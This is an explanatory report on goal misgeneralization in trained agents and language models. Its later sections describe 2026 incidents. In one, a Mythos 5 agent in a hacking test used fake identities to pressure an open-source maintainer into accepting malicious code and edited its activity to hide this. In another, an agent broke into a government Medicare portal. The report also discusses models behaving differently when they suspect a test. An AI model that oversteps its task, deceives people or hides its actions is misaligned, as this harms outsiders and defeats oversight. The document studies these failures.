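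They then trained more agents, putting the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their agent went for coins wherever they lay. The training levels had to include some in which the coin was not at the wall, but not every possible position.

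Shah and colleagues drew on nearly 100 million computer-generated training levels with different layouts, but the agent still learned to run to the end when the coin was always there.

The two teams differ slightly on how completely the agent ignored the coin. Langosco's agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence. In Shah's version, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score.

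In CoinRun the proxy and the goal coincided perfectly during training, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when they coincide only partly. In another of Langosco's games, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth going after. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent had learned to seek keys for their own sake and went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

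### An agent that follows a bad guide

Langosco's team built its test levels to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found a case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow.

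Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and kept losing reward. The agent's observations included its recent reward, so it could have detected the losses, stopped following the anti-expert and tried other orders.

The agent scored far worse than one that moved at random when it was paired with the anti-expert. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which usually earns about zero. Its score was therefore lower when its skills were intact.

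The designers had made following others a reliable way for the agent to earn its reward, though they never rewarded following itself. The agent's original developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners, so that it learns to follow selectively.

Shah and colleagues point out that they and others designed many of the known examples to fail, so the examples show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it will.

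### Two goals that fit the same training

In CoinRun's training levels, the best way to reach the coin was also the best way to reach the wall. An agent seeking either would have earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor one goal over the other.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this situation a formal definition. Let *U* be the intended goal and *U*′ another one. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if, in every training environment σ,

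the policies π that maximise E[*U* | π, σ] = the policies π that maximise E[*U*′ | π, σ]

where E is the expected score. An agent then misgeneralizes if it meets two conditions. In the training environments, it does as well as possible by the intended goal. In the new ones, it does as well as possible by some other goal but very badly by the intended one.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training that is ambiguous in this way could produce an agent with the wrong goal. Their proof assumes that the two goals lead to very different behaviour in some other setting, and that the training method could produce any agent that is capable in training. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible. Real training methods are more likely to produce some goals than others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour proxies that are simpler to detect or that give more frequent reward. "Go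 right" is probably easier to learn than "find the coin", which requires recognising a small object.

The definition also requires a way to tell whether an agent is still pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes. One treats it as an agent heading for some goal *R*, and the other as a device *d* that follows fixed responses. Each explanation gets a probability averaged over all the candidates:

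*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *p*(*R*), summed over possible goals

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *p*(*d*), summed over possible devices

If an agent earns little reward but its behaviour is, on average, more likely to have come from something goal-directed than from something without a goal, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a small grid where an agent had learned to reach a fixed square. After the goal moved, one test path still led reliably to the old square, and they calculated a probability of more than 99.9 percent that something goal-directed had produced it. The probability was only 6.7 percent for a path from a learner that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. They concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

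### Training against the worst shortfall

Moving some of the coins solved the problem in CoinRun because the researchers knew what the proxy was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for a training method that works even when nobody knows the proxy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels. Suppose the best possible reward is one point per level, and pursuing the proxy leads to different behaviour from pursuing the goal on only 1 percent of levels. An agent that pursues the proxy earns nothing on those levels and the full point on the rest, so it averages 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if the developers accept any agent within 0.01 of the best average, they may accept this one. If they then use it where the proxy and the goal differ on every level, it earns nothing.

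The alternative is to look at regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result on a particular level. If *V*(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ, its regret there is

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training seeks the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. In the example, the proxy-seeking agent's average shortfall is 0.01, but its largest regret is 1. A developer who allowed a regret of at most 0.01 on any level would reject it.

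Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the proxy can pass as nearly optimal if the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall the developers tolerate, but that it can't with minimax regret. The proof of the second result starts with an ideal agent that can see which level it is in. That agent could do the best thing on every level, so its regret would be zero everywhere. An agent whose worst regret is within 0.01 of that ideal therefore falls short by at most 0.01 on each level, and so on average over any mixture of levels. Developers don't have to know in advance which proxy to guard against.

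Regret can distinguish between agents even if some levels are impossible, because it measures each agent only against what was achievable. Maximising the lowest reward on any level doesn't work in that case, because every agent's lowest reward is the same.

Developers can't check every level, so they use a program called an adversary to look for levels with high regret and give the agent more practice on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods in three grid worlds. One method stores difficult levels that have come up by chance and replays them. The other also creates new levels by making small random edits to the stored ones. The researchers compared both with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, varying the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

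In the first world, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, agents learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods, 1 percent of levels was enough, and some methods worked with less. In the second world, the cheese was usually on a dish, and ordinary training needed only about 1 percent of levels with the cheese elsewhere. The share needed therefore varies, and the 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

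In the third world, a version of Keys and Chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. An adversary normally has to estimate regret, because it doesn't know the best possible reward on a level. The standard estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on that level minus what it earns now. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimate is close to zero, as if the agent had nothing left to learn there. High rewards were hard to find by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary often failed to select the levels the agent most needed.

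When the researchers gave the editing method the true best reward, calculated by a separate program, the method worked in all three worlds, even with only one separating level in 100,000. That calculation is possible in a small maze but not for most real tasks.

The methods also have to find a separating level. Neither method worked reliably with only the standard estimate of regret when such levels were extremely rare. If there were none to start with, editing could still succeed, but only if the edits could create one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the adversary can search every level in a defined set. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

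### What predicted the goal an agent showed

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict which wrong goal it would pursue. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on a first object and then on a second. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with new colours or shapes. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first.

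The agents' preferences between objects they had never seen together were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using the Elo system that ranks chess players, based on three-quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

One of the two best predictors of what an agent would go for was which features of the original object the network picked up most easily. Agents generally favoured shape over colour. They were drawn most to crosses and least to black, which was also the colour of the maze walls.

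The second was earlier training. Agents trained on one object and then another kept valuing the first object's features, even if the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would therefore tend to learn less about rings than one trained only on rings.

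Brown and Young built a simple model of this process. It represents an agent's values with ten numbers, compared with 4.8 million in the network itself, and simulates how each stage of training changes them. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a single object *a*, the model predicts the value of another object *b* as

*V*(*b*) / *V*(*a*) = *K*(*a*, *b*) / *K*(*a*, *a*)

Here *K*(*a*, *b*) adds up the similarities between each feature of *a* and each feature of *b*. The researchers estimated these similarities from the agents' choices. Their published estimates give the following values:

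| Trained on | Object in the test | What it shares | Predicted value, with the trained object at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross | Shape | 0.63 |
| Red cross | Red plus | Colour | 0.29 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond | Shape | 0.42 |
| Red diamond | Red plus | Colour | 0.73 |

An agent trained on red crosses should prefer crosses of another colour, while one trained on red diamonds should prefer red things of another shape. The real agents differed in the same way. This may also help explain an apparent conflict with Langosco's team, who trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, following colour rather than shape. Whether an agent follows colour or shape seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes, and a general rule such as "networks prefer shape" would have been wrong about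 the agent trained on red diamonds.

For a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with a distracting object in the maze, the full model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 87.7 percent of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3 percent of the time, so including the whole history clearly helped. Including the order of the stages added little, because a version that treated both as simultaneous was right 87.1 percent of the time. When the researchers left out runs in which the agent reached neither object, the full model was right 79.0 percent of the time and the last-stage version 71.7 percent.

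These accuracy figures come from the same agents that the researchers used to fit the model, which would normally inflate them. The effect is probably small here, since the model's error hardly rose on training histories that the researchers had held back. A more serious limit is that the researchers studied only agents in mazes, with one kind of network, one training algorithm and a single training run for each history. Companies train large language models in many more stages on far more varied material, and nobody has shown that ten numbers would describe what such a model values.

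### Language-model agents under pressure

A language model can pick up an unintended rule from a handful of examples, without any training by reward. Shah and colleagues showed the model Gopher ten short dialogues about sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue, two values were missing and the computer asked for them before answering. When they then asked Gopher to work out 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The dialogues fitted the rule of asking for any missing value and the rule of always asking something before answering equally well.

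In more recent experiments, researchers give a language model a written goal and test whether it keeps to it over a long task. They call a gradual departure from the goal "goal drift". Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. During the simulation, the model received news articles and emails from staff and investors that favoured the other goal but did not order it to change course.

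The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that went into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent, the score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was lower emissions. A firm reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. With this kind of reminder, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

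In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models didn't drift over 30 simulated quarters. The older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The instructions hadn't changed, but the record of the task now contained a long series of bad decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted it better. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

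In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions for the first 32 quarters and then switch to profit. The newer models took control of the portfolio ten quarters after GPT-4o-mini should have switched. Most of them recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

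A model's own past actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

The weight a model gives to its standing instructions compared with later messages does not seem to fully explain which models inherited drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting one goal in the standing instructions and a contradictory one in a later message. The GPT-5 models followed the standing instructions every time, but Qwen3-235B, which had readily inherited drift, followed them next most often, ahead of models that had resisted drift better. Arike and colleagues had found another likely cause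 in the older models, which became more prone to repeat patterns in the text as the record grew longer. The inherited drift fits that explanation.

These agents may not have misgeneralized a goal as the CoinRun agent did. They received their goal in writing, and they may have drifted because they continued a pattern, not because training had given them a different goal. The experiments are also small, with ten runs per condition in the trading simulation. Preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. By the end of 2026 the models were at least a year old, so their drift rates are a poor guide to newer agents, including those that acted against real outsiders that year.

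### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

All these experiments infer a goal from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several goals. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to go right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. This is strong evidence that the wall was not the goal, but no series of tests can eliminate every alternative. For example, tests without a purple door cannot distinguish "go right" from "go right unless there is a purple door".

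Shah and colleagues can reply that their definition does not require finding a goal inside the agent. Like Arike and colleagues, they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating a complex system as if it had goals can be useful because it helps predict what the system will do. Brown and Young's scores meet that standard, since they predicted most of the choices that the researchers had held back. A developer who wants to know where an agent will go next may not care whether anything in the network counts as a goal.

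That reply works less well for situations that nobody can test. Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor any of the agents that are equally capable in training, feedback on their answers can't guarantee that it produces the honest one. Testers could expose the CoinRun agent because they knew where they had put the coin, but they can't tell which of the code-labeling agent's answers are wrong if nobody can find the faults.

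Researchers can also look inside the network, as Shah and colleagues recommend. Langosco and colleagues did this with the CoinRun agent, which was trained using an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin and found no discernible difference. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the end wall, but the actor, which had learned from the critic, ran straight through that wall when it could. Because the critic favoured the wall and the actor favoured going right, it may be a mistake to look for a single goal for the whole agent.

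Asking a language model what its goal is also doesn't settle whether it has lost the goal or a skill. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested stated the right goal but left money in the wrong stocks. Unclear wording was part of the problem for some of them. GPT-5-mini stopped making this mistake when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but other models still made it. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had corrected themselves completely in other versions of the task, which suggests they had the necessary skill. But a model that can rebalance a portfolio after a clean record may be unable to do so when it inherits a long record of another model's trades. If so, it lost a skill, but its trades would look the same as if it had lost the goal.

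## 2026: AI agents that acted against real outsiders

In the trading experiments, a model could name the right goal and still leave its money in the wrong stocks. Investigators found a similar gap between answers and actions in 2026, after an agent with access to the real internet attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model.

### A hacking test with the internet switched on

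The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measures what new AI models can do, including how well they can hack. In one kind of test, an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of such a test in July 2026, with seven models and two networks. Mythos 5 did 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did 35.

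The institute gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. But their instructions did not specifically forbid using the internet for the attack or deceiving people.

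Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the task in ten runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

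Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. That is about one in five, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The one-in-five rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack unaided.

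Nobody was watching the agents live. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious submission, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

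During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. It may have attacked only because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Or its limits on whom it would attack may have been so weak that it would have attacked even knowing the person was real.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. The experiments relied on a routine step in long tasks, in which the model summarises an agent's work when the record grows too long for it to process, then continues from the summary.

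The researchers produced a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona", with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real human unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that it could not reach anyone. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the task. They ran 25 samples with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

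The experiment separates the two explanations because they predict different results. If "simulated" and "real" stand for what the model takes the maintainer to be, then

P(attack) = P(attack | simulated) P(simulated) + P(attack | real) P(real)

If the model's only fault was mistaking its target, it should almost never attack a maintainer it believes is a real person, just as a Patriot crew would hold fire after learning that its "missile" was a friendly jet. The attack rate should then fall as the clarifications make the model more likely to believe the maintainer is real. If the model's limits are weak, it will often attack even when it believes the maintainer is real, and the clarifications should make little difference.

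The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. Even with all 16, it continued in 25 of 25 samples. Yet with only about four, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing the attack, so some of these samples may not include a new attempt.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 samples, which is alarming given an explicit ban. But the ban cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 percent, while 16 facts about the target had not cut it at all. Mythos 5 could usually follow a prohibition, but it didn't work out from the facts that it should stop, even though it could say that it should when asked. This favours the weak-limit explanation.

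The researchers also took the 25 samples with 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 again after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, though it had seen nothing to justify the change. The clarifications may therefore have raised P(real) at the start without keeping it high until the model acted. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated could still have contributed to the model's actions, but missing information doesn't explain that belief, because the clarifications had supplied the information.

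The replay also began when the attack was well under way. Menon and colleagues had found that some models continue a bad course of action when they inherit a record of it, and Mythos 5 had a similar record in its summary. Facts that can't stop a model halfway through an attack might still keep it from starting one. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that in ordinary use, people would usually put limits on a task in the instructions, not in a summary.

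### Bad arguments for one conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the project was bait. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't help to tell a real maintainer from an invented one. Mythos 5 also argued that a proper test would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the test. This assumes that the test required the attack. Sometimes it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

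Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. All of the arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model tends towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

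The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so even a poor argument for that conclusion was less likely to strike anyone as clearly invalid. A better test would be a task that the model could finish only if it concluded that somebody was real. If its errors then favored that conclusion, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

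Only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, a mistaken argument about simulation can't fully explain the attack, unless the model assumed it was in a simulation and never wrote that down.

Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in conditions where they correctly said that doing so would harm a real person. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

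### Newer models suspect a test more often

A replay of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so the institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else, and its stated reasons when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
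|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
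| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have tried. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 seem much safer, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. A model that holds back because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently when it doesn't think so.

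The effect could be large. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of runs where it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and never where it does. If it suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, it attacks in about 59 percent of all runs. If a later version suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, it attacks in only 3 percent of all runs, even though it is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Comparing only runs in which a model doesn't mention suspecting a test would help a little, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

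Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, and might hold back on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its task. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models, so newer models are not always safer, at least in simulations.

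An attack can do harm even when the model carrying it out describes the world as simulated. Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer that way. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this idea appeared in model outputs in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. They advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

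### The breach of the Medicare portal

Five weeks before the institute's test, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, though its assigned task was only to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months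 After Medicare Portal Access*. The two dates are compatible because it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, in an email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept its access.

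The email describes what the agent did but not what it treated as permitted. Its actions suggest that it considered data behind a barrier available for its research if it could get through. But an agent that knew the data were off limits and took them anyway would have acted the same way.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there didn't notice the message until the next afternoon, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

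Albanese made the breach public later that month. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially affected, and that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The institute's staff had stopped Mythos 5 within an hour of an alert, but the Australian officials had no chance to intervene because they didn't know an agent was there.

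### What could explain the two cases

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which is some evidence that a mistaken belief explains its behavior. But this explanation better fits four other incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those incidents, Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In the institute's replays, by contrast, Mythos 5 had correct information and attacked anyway. The published Medicare emails contain no sign that OpenAI's agent thought the portal was simulated, though they don't rule it out.

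An overbroad idea of the task explains more of what Mythos 5 did. In its hacking test, the agent had to break into things, and it had access to the whole internet with no specific ban on attacks there. It could have treated everyone it could reach as part of the exercise. The sharp effect of the explicit ban fits this explanation, but the model's own answers count against it, because they often described the attack as outside the task. The Medicare agent would have needed an even broader idea of its task, since research on medical spending doesn't normally involve breaking into anything.

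Both agents were persistent. The Medicare agent moved on to a second government body after failing at the first. In the institute's test, faulty instructions led agents in some runs to conclude that they couldn't reach the flag without going beyond the task, and UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage agents to overstep. But in other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted against outsiders. Persistence also explains only why an agent keeps looking for a solution, not why it accepts one that involves somebody else's computer.

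Both agents ran without the usual safeguards, which explains how they reached real outsiders but not why they tried. The replays also had the cyber classifiers off, so they don't show how often those filters would have stopped Mythos 5. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests.

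Such measures can limit the damage whatever the cause, but a monitor that relies on an agent's account of what it is doing can make the same mistake as the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made the action look acceptable.

The Mythos 5 case resembles goal misgeneralization, because the model kept its skills and could state the limit it was breaking. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task. If so, Mythos 5 may have learned to finish tasks by any means, whereas its developers wanted it to use only acceptable ones.

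But a badly specified reward could cause the same behaviour. If training rewarded finished tasks even when the model had overstepped, the model learned to do what was rewarded, which is a different failure from the CoinRun agent's. Telling the two apart would require knowing which tasks Mythos 5 trained on and what was rewarded in them. The institute didn't have that information, and it describes its evidence about training as relatively indirect. There is even less reason to use the label for the Medicare agent, because the public record doesn't establish what the agent was trying to respect.

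## How far the shootdowns are evidence about AI goals

People who cite the shootdowns as a warning about AI rely on an argument by analogy with three premises:

1. In the shootdowns, the machinery for tracking and hitting a target worked.
2. The objects that the weapon or its crew treated as targets no longer matched the ones that its designers and users intended.
3. A trained AI agent can fail in the same form, by keeping its skills in a new setting but pursuing something other than the intended goal.

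The conclusion is that the shootdowns are evidence about how AI agents will fail.

The experiments with CoinRun and similar games support the third premise without any help from the military cases. What the shootdowns add depends on which claim about AI someone wants to support. Let *H* be the claim that trained agents often learn the wrong goal, and let *S* be the shootdowns. Then

P(*H* | *S*) / P(not *H* | *S*) = [P(*S* | *H*) / P(*S* | not *H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)]

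The first fraction on the right is about 1 because a Patriot battery using criteria that engineers wrote would have shot down the Tornado whether or not reinforcement learning tends to produce wrong goals. The shootdowns therefore barely change the odds of *H*.

The shootdowns are evidence that people often fail to catch the rare errors of a system that is usually right. If people rarely missed such errors, somebody would probably have stopped more of these attacks. The shootdowns are therefore much more useful as evidence about the tests, warnings and supervisors around a misdirected system than about how a system comes to be misdirected.

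### Seven cases compared

| Case | What the category was for | What had changed | Was the picture of the object right? | Who could stop it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aircraft attacking the ship | The cruiser was fighting close to an airfield that airliners used | Yes, but the crew misreported it | Captain and crew | About four minutes |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Iraqi aircraft in a closed zone | Helicopters could enter before the fighters, and carried extra fuel tanks | No, the pilots saw Hinds | Both pilots, AWACS crew | Minutes, with no need to hurry |
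| A-6E and the Yugiri, 1996 | Missiles flying at the ship | A friendly jet was towing the practice target | Yes, but jet and target moved alike | Gunnery officer, captain | Enough to call the jet first |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world | Friendly jets were descending nearby, one with a dead transponder | Position right, type wrong | Battery crew | A minute, or under ten seconds |
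| Hornet, 2003 | Ballistic missiles | Many radars were working close together | No, and the "missile" may not have existed | Tactical director, battery crews | Seconds |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Attacking aircraft and missiles | The launcher had moved, and airliners were still flying | Direction wrong, height and speed right | Operator | About ten seconds |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | Anti-ship missiles | IFF and Link 16 were failing | Position right, friendly marks missing | Captain, watch team, carrier staff | Enough, according to investigators |

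The times for the two airliners come from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems and several of their worst accidents. The table leaves out the frigate Jarrett because nobody established whether its gun malfunctioned. It also leaves out the helicopter at Srinagar because the official statements include little about how the crew that shot it down had classified it.

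The weapons hit aircraft in all seven cases, although the interceptors that destroyed the Hornet may have been chasing something else. It is much harder to find a case where the target category no longer matched the intention. The Tornado is the best example, because the computer had a real object in the right place and its criteria for a missile were loose enough to include the aircraft. The Yugiri's gun is also a fair example.

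The other five fit less well. The Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 had a rotated screen. Bode and Watts report that the operator was probably working in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to meet a computer's criteria for one. The Gettysburg crew's screen did not mark friendly aircraft. On the Vincennes, the computer was right about the airliner, but the crew was wrong. A category did fail when pilots shot down the Black Hawks, but it was the pilots' own rather than a computer's.

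### Engineers wrote the rules

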